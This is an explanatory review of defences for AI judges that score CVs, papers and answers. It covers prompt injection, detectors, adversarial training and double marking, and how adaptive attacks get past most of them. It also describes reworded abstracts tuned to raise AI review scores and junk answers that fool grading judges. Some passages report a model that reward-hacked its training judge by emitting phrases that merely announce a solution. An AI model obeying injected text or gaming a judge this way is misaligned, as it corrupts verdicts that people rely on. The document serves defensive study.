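Proof of origin is most useful when a system trusts some senders and not others. An office assistant might act on a manager's email and ignore a stranger's, so it matters whether the email really came from the manager. In an evaluation, the organisation usually already knows that the text comes from its author, who has the most to gain from a false verdict. Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, calls job candidates "untrusted by construction" for this reason. Even a perfect provenance check would confirm only that the text came from an interested party, which is no evidence of good faith.

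Barach tested separating candidates' text from the operator's instructions, using a simulated screener instead of a real model. Three kinds of filter without separation still let 16.7% of attacks through, while separation alone stopped all 72. Its perfect result was built into the simulation, because the screener never followed instructions in the candidate's section. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to maintain the separation only partly.

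Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not catch a visible lie about the applicant's experience, because the screener is supposed to assess that text. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs from a commercial screening company. The study found hidden injections in about 1% of them and reported that invented qualifications could work more reliably than instructions. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) likewise says that defences that separate instructions from data do not protect research agents against text that contains no instructions.

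Provenance can help with false claims when the evidence comes from someone who doesn't benefit from the verdict. If a university signs its degree certificates, an employer can check a claimed degree without relying on the applicant's word, and the applicant cannot alter the certificate unnoticed. Provenance helps less with reference letters. A signature can prove that the referee sent the letter, but referees often want the applicant to succeed, and the letter could also contain an instruction to the judge.

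## Warnings, detectors and training: how well they hold against attackers who adapt

Suppose a job applicant ends a CV with a polite request for a high score, in ordinary black type. Cleaning leaves the request in, and a provenance check confirms only that the applicant wrote it. The employer can still warn the judge, run the CV through a detector first, choose a model trained to ignore instructions in data, or have the judge assess the CV twice under different conditions. Each of these defences can do well against static attacks, but most do far worse against adaptive attacks, which an author can attempt by practising on a similar judge before submitting.

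### How the four defences work

A warning in the rubric tells the judge to ignore any instructions in the submission, and markers can show where the submission starts and ends, as in the templates described earlier. Spotlighting uses special symbols to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the real instructions after the submission. These measures cost almost nothing and can be used with any model, but they help only if the judge acts on them.

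A detector is a separate program or model that flags texts likely to contain an injection. Many detectors are small classifiers trained on harmless texts and known injections. The detector estimates the probability that a text contains an injection, and the organisation sets the threshold at which it holds or rejects a submission.

Training changes the judge itself. One form is instruction ranking, the training mentioned earlier that gives outside text the least authority. In adversarial training, developers collect injections that work on the model and train it to respond as if the injections were absent. SecAlign, a well-known method, does this with pairs of answers. For a reviewing model, the preferred answer y⁺ could be its review of the clean paper, and the rejected answer y⁻ its review of the same paper with an injection. Training then reduces

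loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

where π(y) is the probability of review y when the model reads the injected paper, π₀(y) is that probability before training, β is a constant that scales the comparison, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the clean review becomes more likely and the manipulated one less likely. This requires access to the model's weights, which an organisation that rents a model usually lacks.

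Counterfactual evaluation tests whether the verdict depends on what it should. The judge assesses the submission twice, once normally and once with something important changed, such as the correct answer in the marking scheme. If the verdict stays favourable when it should have changed, something in the submission is probably controlling it.

### One reviewer under attack

Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, compared several defences on one AI reviewer, the open model DeepReviewer-14B. In their own training method, also called SafeReview, a small attacking model learns to write injections that raise the reviewer's scores, the reviewer trains on those injections, and the attacker then starts again on the improved reviewer. They ran three rounds on 500 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and tested the result on 1,286 papers from ICLR 2024. Each injection added 8 to 12 sentences to the paper.

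In the table, a false acceptance is a paper that the conference rejected but the AI reviewer accepted. Rank agreement is Spearman's correlation with the human scores.

| Condition | False acceptances | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean papers, no defence | 30.1% | 0.365 |
| Attacked, no defence | 48.3% | 0.354 |
| Attacked, warning | 43.6% | 0.365 |
| Attacked, SecAlign | 40.5% | 0.343 |
| Attacked, SafeReview | 38.2% | 0.409 |
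| Attacked, detector | 10.6% | 0.270 |

The reviewer was poor even without an attack, accepting 30.1% of the papers the conference had rejected and rejecting 45.9% of those the conference had accepted. The attack raised the false acceptance rate by 18.2 percentage points. The warning removed 4.7 of those points, SecAlign 7.8 and SafeReview 10.1, so even the best of the three removed little more than half of that increase.

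The gap between SecAlign and SafeReview is weak evidence of a real difference. The test set included about 850 rejected papers, which gives each percentage a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the two differ by 2.3 points. The SecAlign figures are also identical to the study's figures for a single round of its own training, so the comparison may be between one round and several. With a larger attacking model, false acceptances rose to 56.4% with no defence, 46.6% after one round of training and 45.3% with SafeReview.

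SafeReview did not make the reviewer worse at judging honest papers. False acceptances of these papers stayed about the same at 29.5%, and false rejections fell from 45.9% to 36.7%. This is an advantage over a defence that makes the judge more likely to reject any paper, honest or not.

The choice of cut-off complicates all these figures. Xin and colleagues reset it for each condition so that the top third of scores would pass, roughly the share that the conference had accepted. This suits a conference with a fixed number of places, but it would hide an attack that raised every score equally, which an exam board with a fixed pass mark would notice. But the published error rates imply that more than a third passed: about 38% of the clean papers, 57% of the attacked papers with no defence and 48% with SafeReview. Tied scores could explain the excess, because all papers that scored exactly at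 the cut-off would pass.

### Why the detector rejected so many good papers

The detector, Llama Prompt Guard 2, allowed the fewest false acceptances, but the system using it also rejected 88.1% of the good papers. Xin and colleagues call this over-blocking, but their test cannot show that, because the good papers also contained injections. A perfect detector would have flagged all of them, and the system would have rejected them all, because it gave every flagged paper the lowest possible score. The study does not report how often the detector flags clean papers, so honest authors cannot tell from it how likely their papers are to be wrongly flagged.

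Raising the detector's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have led to fewer flags and fewer rejections of good papers, but the false rejection rate rose from 88.1% to 93.8%. Resetting the acceptance cut-off may have caused this. Either way, 88.1% is not a reliable estimate of how often the detector would reject an honest paper.

The result shows the problem with treating a flag as a verdict on quality. If the organisers' rule is to reject any paper that contains an injection, the system did roughly what they wanted. But an automatic score of 1 does not measure how good the paper is, so organisers who want to know that need a fresh assessment.

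Long texts also increase the risk of false alarms. Prompt Guard can read at most 512 tokens at a time, and the papers averaged about 10,000, so the researchers split each paper into overlapping windows, roughly 25 for a paper of average length. They flagged a paper if any window exceeded the threshold. A detector that wrongly flags one clean window in 200 would wrongly flag about 12% of clean papers of this length if its errors were independent (1 − 0.995^25). A false-alarm rate measured on short messages is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for theses or court filings.

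When injections are rare, a detector with a low false-alarm rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions contain an injection, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It will correctly flag 90 submissions and wrongly flag 198. A flag is then a good reason for someone to look at the passage, but more than two thirds of the flagged authors have done nothing wrong.

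### When four reviewers agree

DeepReviewer simulates four reviewers and averages their ratings. In a group of 140 papers, the attack reduced the average standard deviation of the four ratings from 0.88 (about the spread of 3, 5, 5 and 5) to 0.09. After the attack, the four ratings were usually identical, and almost always 6, the lowest rating that counts as acceptance. The wording of the four reviews stayed as varied as before, so an editor could have read four apparently independent reports that all recommended acceptance. SafeReview brought the spread of the ratings back up to 0.78.

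The defence had succeeded on these 140 papers, so the collapse may be less complete across all attacked papers. It still explains how an attack that raised the average rating only from 5.38 to 5.60 could cause so many false acceptances, since a paper just below the acceptance threshold needs only a slightly higher rating to cross it.

Agreement among four people is reassuring because each has formed an opinion separately, but here one model wrote all four reviews in a single response after reading the injection. Running the model four times in separate conversations would stop one simulated reviewer from influencing the next, but every run would still be vulnerable to the injection. Averaging reduces random differences between ratings, but if an injection adds a point to every rating, it also adds a point to the average.

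The same applies to a majority vote. If an injection fools a single judge 30% of the time, it will fool a majority of five judges only about 16% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. If the five are copies that succeed and fail together, the figure stays at 30%. Adding judges can also increase the risk. An injection that fools each independent judge 74% of the time will fool a majority of five about 88% of the time.

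Using different models helps more. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* reports that an adaptive attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against the small open model Gemma-3-4B and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. Gemma-3-4B was the most vulnerable open model, so part of the improvement comes from adding models that are harder to attack. Different models also share some weaknesses, since up to 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another. An author who tuned an injection against the whole committee would probably succeed more than 19.3% of the time.

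An organisation could treat unusually close agreement between ratings as a warning sign, particularly when every rating is exactly the pass mark. But papers without injected prompts sometimes get identical ratings too, and an attacker who knew about the check could ask the model for mixed ratings.

### Judging twice

The clearest test of counterfactual evaluation uses short answers with a known solution. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, had a model mark each answer twice, first against the true solution and then against a false one. One question asked for the name of the singer Nana Mouskouri's backing group, where the true answer is "The Athenians" and the false one might be "Penguin". An honest correct answer should pass the first marking and fail the second. If an answer passes both, the model cannot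 have been comparing it with the solution, so the system reports an attack.

The method targets what the researchers call blind attacks, in which the verdict does not depend on the true answer. An instruction to mark the answer correct is one example. Modern models mostly resisted such instructions in early experiments, so Liu and colleagues tested a subtler attack, submitting the question itself, slightly reworded, as the answer. With ordinary marking, this fooled GPT-4o 95.8% of the time and o1 99.8%.

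With the second marking, the F1 score for detecting these attacks was 95.8% for GPT-4o and 99.8% for o1. The extra check slightly reduced the share of correct answers that GPT-4o accepted, from 97.8% to 94.7%, and left o1's share unchanged at 98.5%. Weaker judges gained much less. GPT-3.5-turbo's F1 score for detecting attacks was only 56.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B accepted just 20.2% of correct answers, partly because it sometimes returned no verdict. All of these models are now old, but the pattern suggests that a small open model may not be able to apply the check.

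The method doubles the number of calls to the judge. It needs even more if the organisation tries several false answers in case one happens to overlap with the true one. It also needs a known solution, so it suits quizzes and benchmarks better than essays, CVs or research papers. An exam board could try something similar by asking the judge to mark an essay as an answer to an unrelated question, which an honest essay should fail, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

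They also did not test an attacker who knew about the second marking. MELON, a defence for AI agents, also runs the model twice under different conditions and looks for actions that appear in both runs. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past it 76% of the time without using knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. The attacks succeeded by affecting only the real run. A judge that marks twice probably has the same weakness, because an injection that can influence the verdict may also be able to limit that influence to one of the markings.

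### How defences fare when the attack changes

MELON was one of twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues examined. The researchers, who came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and other groups, chose an attack for each defence instead of reusing a fixed list. Most of the attacks ran in a loop in which a program proposed injections, tried them, scored the results and used the scores to produce better ones. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

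Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also beat three detectors more than 90% of the time and a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. One of the three was an earlier version of Prompt Guard or a closely related one. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

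Most of these tests concerned agents or jailbreaks, but one was close to evaluation. It tested Data Sentinel, a defence meant to protect a model that sorted texts into categories. The researchers made the model perform a different sorting task with over 80% accuracy, and the defence detected nothing. The attack changed what the categories meant but not the form of the output, just as an injection aimed at a judge would.

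Attackers in the detector tests could see the detector's confidence after each attempt and had plenty of computing power, advantages that an essay writer would not have. An organisation can and should withhold the confidence score. But human contestants succeeded even with limited information about the system, which suggests that secrecy alone is not enough.

Zhou and colleagues found the same kind of gap in an actual reviewing task, using attacks that took less effort. They instructed DeepSeek to look for injections in a paper, report them and then score the paper without obeying them. It detected 99 of 100 strong but fixed injections and gave those papers a mean score of 7.27, close to the 7.06 for clean papers. They then asked a model to write injections that would avoid detection, without letting it refine them through repeated attempts. DeepSeek detected 24 out of 100 of these, and the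 mean score rose to 8.11.

The first test also produced large errors in individual scores, even though the average was near normal. Twenty-five papers scored more than 1.5 points above their clean scores, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below. Some of these differences are presumably noise, but a judge can evidently detect an injection and still score the paper too high or too low. In the second test, the judge had detected the injections in five of the papers with inflated scores.

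Short tests can miss a failure. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an AI attacker try to extract secrets from a model's instructions, with ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, most defences had begun to leak but none had failed completely. Security warnings then failed in round 49, marks around the untrusted text in round 84, and a written ranking of instructions in round 247. In each campaign, the breakthrough came suddenly after a long run of near-failures. The study comes partly from a company that sells tests of this kind.

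One defence in that study, ordinary software that blocked any response containing text from the secret instructions, held throughout 15,000 attempts. It worked because the forbidden text was known in advance. A similar filter can't protect a judge's scores, because every score on the scale is sometimes the right one.

### Does better training solve the problem?

MetaSecAlign was trained on a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues argue that such training rarely protects against new ones. They draw on earlier work with image classifiers, where adversarial training gave meaningful protection only if the developers kept generating new attacks against the model during training. SafeReview and RETA, a defence for agents, both do this.

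In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences before designing their own, RETA. On one small model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on 40 scenarios they had chosen as vulnerable and the static ones on 420. They concluded that existing defences check whether a text looks like an injection, so an attacker can evade them by rewording it, and that training often covers too few types of attack.

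RETA rewards the attacking model for variety as well as success, and trains the defending model to check whether each action serves the user's task. After this training, six adaptive attacks each succeeded less than 10% of the time. This is a much better result than SafeReview's, but the check works partly because an agent's task rules out most actions. For example, sending money to a stranger is unrelated to booking a flight. But giving an essay full marks is always related to the task of scoring it, so a judge would have to check whether the essay supports the score, and the injection distorts that judgement.

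SafeReview's test was also milder than the others described here. Its attacker wrote a single injection for each paper, without trying several on the reviewer and keeping the best. An author with access to a copy of the reviewer could try several, so the rate of false acceptances may be higher than the reported 38.2%. Even in this milder test, the attack changed the decision on 30.4% of the borderline rejects that SafeReview assessed.

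### Why the newest models look both safe and unsafe

Two results from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. As mentioned earlier, attacks carried over from a public contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But when Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran their own attack on seven models, the most robust, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in only 66% of scenarios, and the other six resisted in 1% to 10%.

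One reason is that the contest attacks are now static. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that every model failed at least once. Those people adapted their attacks to the models. Anyone who reuses the attacks on a newer model is testing it against injections that were written for earlier models and that its developers have had time to learn from.

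The DeepMind attack adapted to each model. Sixteen AI agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and saw which attempts had come closest. Each agent could query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries. A scenario counted as broken if any attempt worked.

That way of counting is the other reason, because even rare successes add up over many attempts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 0.13% per attempt would break a third of scenarios within 320 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and here the later ones broke more scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within the first 150 queries and in 21 more over the remaining 170.

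Attack success depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. The 66% figure is for Gemini 4 Argon attacking itself. Weaker models, including three open-weight ones, succeeded against it in less than 4% of scenarios within 150 queries. A well-defended model may be safe from most casual attackers for now, but this protection will shrink as stronger models become widely available.

The DeepMind figures come from attacks on agents, so they are not failure rates for judges. The attacker had to make an agent use an unrelated tool with exactly the right details, for example to record someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. A judge might be easier to manipulate, because the author only has to change a score that the judge was already going to give. The researchers also switched off the safety filters and other outside defences around the Gemini models, so a complete system might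 do better. In a small extra test with those defences on, an attack by the open model GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries.

### Reading the figures in system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection, and OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are useful signs of progress, but an exam board can't learn from either how many marks an injection would change.

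More precise figures can also be ambiguous. Digital Applied (2026) reports from Anthropic's June 2026 card that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, against 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate per attempt, and attempts are independent, the attacker would break about 56% of scenarios. If it is the share of scenarios broken, the attacker would almost always fail. Anyone choosing a judge needs to know which of these rates a card gives and whether the attacker could adapt.

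A test of the actual judge is more informative. The tester should know the rubric and the defences, have a capable model to write injections, and get a few hundred attempts at each weak submission. The tester should then record the share of submissions that at least one attempt pushed over the pass mark. The organisation can also make such attempts harder for real authors. A website that lets candidates resubmit an essay as often as they like and shows a new score each time gives an attacker all the feedback needed. Limiting resubmissions, or delaying the scores until the deadline has passed, removes that feedback, although authors can still practise on their own model.

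## Text written to please the model that contains no instruction

An author who tests a paper on a model before submitting it may not need an instruction to get a better rating. Suppose the author has a model write twenty versions of the abstract, asks an AI reviewer to rate the paper with each, and submits the version that scored best. The file contains no hidden text, the text comes from the author, and no sentence tells the reviewer what to do. The paper's rating may still improve, even though the research is the same.

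### Twenty abstracts for a dollar

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly this in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*. Their main experiment used 80 rejected conference papers, half written by people and half generated by AI, and changed only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. In most runs, a model wrote four new versions of the abstract in each of five rounds. An AI reviewer reviewed the paper six times with each version, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. This produced 20 abstracts and 120 practice reviews per paper, took about five minutes and cost about a dollar.

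The researchers tried three ways of rewriting the abstract: keeping its exact meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and strengthening its claims. They compared eight reviews of the original with eight of the new version, and counted an attack as successful if the mean rating rose and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. With the best of the three ways for each paper, about 38% of attacks succeeded. Ratings of these papers rose by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

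Those averages leave out the failures. If the other papers' ratings did not change, the average gain over all papers would be about 0.5 points for Gemini and 0.3 for GPT. The 38% figure is more reliable. With three attempts per paper, a test at the 5% level could produce false successes in at most 15% of papers, so noise cannot explain most of that figure. The study also reports that the mean rating rose by some amount for more than 60% of papers, but this is weak evidence. If the new abstracts made no difference, at least one of three versions would still score higher than the original 75% of the time, ignoring ties.

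The scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, even though the experiments and results were unchanged. Fluency was measured only by how predictable the text was to GPT-2 XL, an old language model. By that measure, the new abstracts were no more fluent than the old ones, and those written from a summary were slightly less fluent. Some abstracts could still have become clearer to human readers without the measure showing it.

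Abstracts tuned on one model also worked on other models and with other review prompts, less often but with gains of similar size. Results were weaker for 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, which were about twice as long as the conference papers. The attack succeeded on four of them (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT, and one is the number expected by chance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that inflated reviews could push editors towards acceptance, but this is an inference because no editors took part in the study. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis in which AI-assisted reviews raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.1%, but that analysis covered ordinary reviews, not manipulated ones. The researchers also assumed that human experts would find the old and new abstracts equally good. They had a model check the meaning for one of the three approaches,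 but did not ask human reviewers to compare the versions.

### Searching works better than rewriting

Other experiments have changed more of the paper, with effects ranging from large to almost none. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) let a model revise the framing throughout a paper but not its data, tables, figures, equations or proofs. For up to eight rounds, the model read the reviews, revised the paper and kept only versions that got better reviews. Mean ratings rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

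Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had a model rewrite each of 60 papers once after seeing an AI review, at about $0.25 per paper. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. Some of the rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support, so the gain did not come from style alone.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) gives the most reason to doubt that cosmetic editing raises scores. The researchers put 984 papers through ten rounds of review and cosmetic editing, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. Scores rose for 36% of papers and fell for 22%. But when the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% of scores rose and 28% fell, so editing increased the share of papers with higher scores by only about nine percentage points. With a prompt based on one from Baumann and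 colleagues, the effect was not significant at the strict level the researchers had set. An editor allowed to invent results did no better than one limited to cosmetic changes.

| Study | What changed | Did scores decide which version to keep? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Abstract | Yes | 38% of attacks succeeded |
| Yang and colleagues | Framing of the whole paper | Yes, along with changes in the comments | Mean gain of 1.21 |
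| Baumann and colleagues | Whole text, once | No | Mean gain of 0.45 |
| Hatzel and colleagues | Cosmetic edits, ten rounds | No | 36% rose, against 27% without edits |

The studies used different models and papers, but the table suggests that trying many versions and keeping the best raises scores more than rewriting alone. Hatzel and colleagues' editor responded to each review but never discarded an edit for lowering the score. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly on a subset of their papers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer, a single rewrite gained 0.33 points and their full search gained 1.53. Unlike Hatzel and colleagues, they did not have the unedited paper reviewed a second time as a control, so some of the 1.53 may come from the search keeping versions that scored higher by chance.

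### What the judge rewards

Newer reviewing models still respond to framing. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 120 conference submissions in opposite directions, for example with bolder or more cautious claims of novelty. They then gave the versions to five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The emphasis on evidence mattered most. Versions that stressed how well a paper's results compared with others' scored about 0.6 points higher than versions that played this down, and were 13 percentage points more likely to be rated 6 or higher. Claims of novelty had nearly as large an effect, while complex vocabulary made almost no difference.

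Much of the novelty effect came from lower ratings for cautious claims. Bolder claims raised the average rating by 0.19 points, but more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. An honest author who hedges may therefore lose marks even if nobody else is trying to manipulate the judge.

A stricter prompt did not solve this. It told the reviewer to demand concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Ratings fell by an average of 1.36 points, but the gap between the two ways of presenting evidence grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points.

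In several of these studies, papers with low initial scores gained the most, probably in part because of regression to the mean. In Li, Wang and colleagues' data, the papers an AI reviewer had rated lowest tended to rise even when the rewrite played down their evidence, and those rated highest tended to fall. When the researchers grouped the papers by human ratings instead, weak papers were not consistently easier to inflate.

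In Yang and colleagues' experiment, editing gained praise more easily than it removed criticism. The reviewer rated a paper's strengths higher after 86.1% of editing rounds, but rated its weaknesses as more severe after 31.6%, and overall scores sometimes rose even then. Ratings levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper had a concrete gap, such as experiments on a single dataset. A judge with a pass mark of 6 may therefore still reject many such papers that a judge with a pass mark of 5 would accept.

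### Answers with no content

Some earlier attacks used answers with no relevant content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested "null models", which return the same answer to every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, a null model had a win rate of 86.5%. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues had introduced with their work on judges. The researchers crafted the answer to mislead the judge, so it is closer to an injection than a reworded abstract is. Software can easily detect a model that repeats one answer, but the researchers warn that an attacker could use a language model to write less conspicuous ones.

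Judges that provide training rewards often compare an answer with a known solution and return a yes or no. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted as correct up to 35% of answers consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon. Some judges were also fooled by phrases that only announce a solution. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, a model learned this by itself during training and ended up producing little except such phrases, because they earned the reward.

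This problem has at least a partial fix. The researchers' own judges, called Master-RMs, almost never accepted the ten strings in the test, but the test was static, so other strings might still work. A developer can also have ordinary software reject answers with no content before the judge reads them. The check described earlier for short answers, which marks each answer a second time against a false solution, should catch the rest. Neither measure helps with a reworded abstract, which has content and no single correct solution.

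### Human reviewers respond to style too

Readers may object that good writing has always helped authors. In an experiment by Feld, Lines and Ross, 30 economists each judged the original versions of five papers by PhD students and the language-edited versions of five others. They rated the edited papers higher and were more likely to accept them for a conference. The economists had to work quickly, spending less than eight minutes on each paper, according to Conversable Economist's *better writing is perceived as better thinking* (2024).

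The closest comparison of people and models on the same texts comes from medicine. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 abstracts that presented a cancer treatment favourably although the trial had found no significant benefit, a practice called spin. Each had a matching version without the spin. In an earlier trial, cancer researchers had rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial, on a scale from 0 to 10, when the abstract contained spin. Spin raised the ratings of all 22 models tested by more than that. When three of the models rated plain-language summaries of the abstracts, spin raised their ratings by 2.5 to 4.3 points, about as much as it had with the abstracts themselves.

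Experts also rated trials reported with spin 0.59 points lower for rigour, according to *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*. The models could usually notice the spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified it correctly 97% of the time when asked, but models that were good at this still inflated their ratings.

All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier. Li, Wang and colleagues found much smaller effects with newer reviewers and whole papers, so the gap between models and experts may have narrowed. To find out, human reviewers would have to assess the original and edited versions of a large set of papers, as Hatzel and colleagues recommend.

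Even if such text influenced human reviewers as much as models, an author could still test drafts on a model before submitting. The model can score twenty versions of an abstract six times each with no memory of the earlier versions, which no human reviewer could do. Baumann and colleagues also found that the same rewriting method can work on several models, as injections can.

The author may not have the exact judge to practise on, which lowers the success rate. Baumann and colleagues want conferences to publish the prompts and model versions they use so that outsiders can audit them, but publishing these before the deadline would let authors practise on the same judge. Conferences could give these details to independent auditors first and publish them once submissions have closed. A conference that offers authors AI feedback on their drafts should also avoid using the same model and prompt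 as the judge.

### Where editing ends and manipulation begins

One paper in Yang and colleagues' experiment reported tests on two datasets, and the AI reviewer criticised it for using so few. After a rewrite described the datasets as complementary, the reviewer listed them as a strength. The paper's overall rating rose from 3 to 6, although the rewrite added no new experiments.

Stating clearly that there are two datasets would be honest editing, while claiming that the method works in general would be false. "Complementary" is harder to classify, because readers can't tell from the finished paper whether it is a fair description that the author had forgotten to include or a word the author kept only because it scored well.

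Yang and colleagues' rules for their experiment are a useful starting point. Authors could freely rewrite the introduction and discussion if they added no unsupported claims, and could rephrase the methods and analysis if the facts stayed the same, but they could not change the evidence. An editor can check a paper against such rules by comparing its claims with its results. But a paper can follow all of them and still be the highest-scoring version found by a search.

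A ban on searching for wording that the model favours would be very hard to enforce, because authors can test drafts in private and using a model to improve one's writing is normal and often permitted. Baumann and colleagues point out that even an automated rewrite of a whole paper need not break any current conference policy. Extending the rules on injection to all text written to influence the verdict would make matters worse, since every author writes to persuade. It seems fairer to penalise unsupported claims and treat any remaining effect of wording as a fault in the judging model.

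### No defence against injection removes this risk

Sanitisation would leave the reworded abstract unchanged, a provenance check would confirm that it came from the author, and an ideal injection detector would correctly find no injection. A detector with a threshold low enough to flag persuasive writing would also flag most good papers. Training a judge to ignore instructions in a submission does not help either, because the judge still has to take the author's claims into account.

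Baumann and colleagues therefore make resistance to gaming a condition for automating peer review. They don't think it is enough, because questions such as who is accountable for a bad review would remain. They want organisers to test a judge against rewritten papers as well as injections before using it.

An organisation can adapt the tests described earlier by having a model search for wording that scores better, without changing any facts, instead of adding an injection. The judge should then mark the highest-scoring versions again, and the unedited copies a second time for comparison. Human examiners should also mark both versions without knowing which is which. If they prefer the new version as much as the judge does, the rewording has probably just improved the text.

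## Estimating how many wrong verdicts remain

An organisation that has tested its judge and its defences can estimate how many false acceptances injections will still cause. The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

false acceptances = N × a × p × f

N is the number of submissions, a is the share that contain an attempted injection, p is the share of attempts that get past the defences, and f is the share of those that flip the verdict from reject to accept. Suppose, purely for illustration, that N is 10,000, a is 1%, p is 20% and f is 30%. There would be 100 attempts, of which 20 would get past the defences and six would cause false acceptances.

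An injection in a strong submission can't cause a false acceptance, because the judge should have accepted it anyway. If a test on weak texts finds a flip rate of 40%, and three quarters of the attempts that get through are in weak texts, f is 40% × 0.75, or 30%. The estimate leaves out the mistakes the judge makes without any injection, which may be far more common. The AI reviewer that Xin and colleagues tested made many mistakes even when nobody attacked it.

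### Which input matters most

Doubling a, p or f doubles the result, so the most important input is the one that could be furthest from its assumed value. Because the organisation knows N, the table changes only a, p and f, one at a time.

| Input | Assumed value | Range | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with an attempt | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.6 to 60 |
| Share of attempts stopped | 80% | 99% to 5% | 0.3 to 28.5 |
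| Share of the rest that flip | 30% | 2% to 80% | 0.4 to 16 |

The range for attempts comes from reports about hiring, discussed below. The range for attempts stopped reflects the gap between static and adaptive attacks on some defences. The lowest flip rate is close to GPT-5.4's result in the large comparison of judges described earlier. The highest comes from another test by Xin and colleagues, who used injections developed on a different model. These raised the false acceptance rate of a preview of Gemini 3 Flash from 19.9% to 84.1%, so about 80% of its correct rejections flipped. The same calculation gives 28% for GPT-5.4.

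The formula gives 0.002 false acceptances with all three inputs at their best values and 760 with all three at their worst. An organisation therefore can't tell from published figures alone whether to expect none or hundreds. The share of attempts has the widest range and is cheap to investigate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* that their faster detector can scan about 200,000 résumés for $20.

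If the share of attempts stopped drops from 98% to 96%, the number of false acceptances doubles, which is easy to miss when looking only at the share stopped.

### Defences that fail together

Organisations often use several defences, or layers, and multiply their miss rates. If two layers each miss 20% of attempts, this gives 4%, and the six false acceptances in the example fall to 1.2. The calculation is correct only if the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

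P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each layer misses 20%, the square root is 0.16.

| Correlation ρ | Attempts that both layers miss | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 3.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 6 |

A correlation near 0.5 is realistic for similar layers. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models and fixed rules on 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard should block. Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. When Yang paired one of these models with the rules, which missed 13.4% alone, both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses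 were independent.

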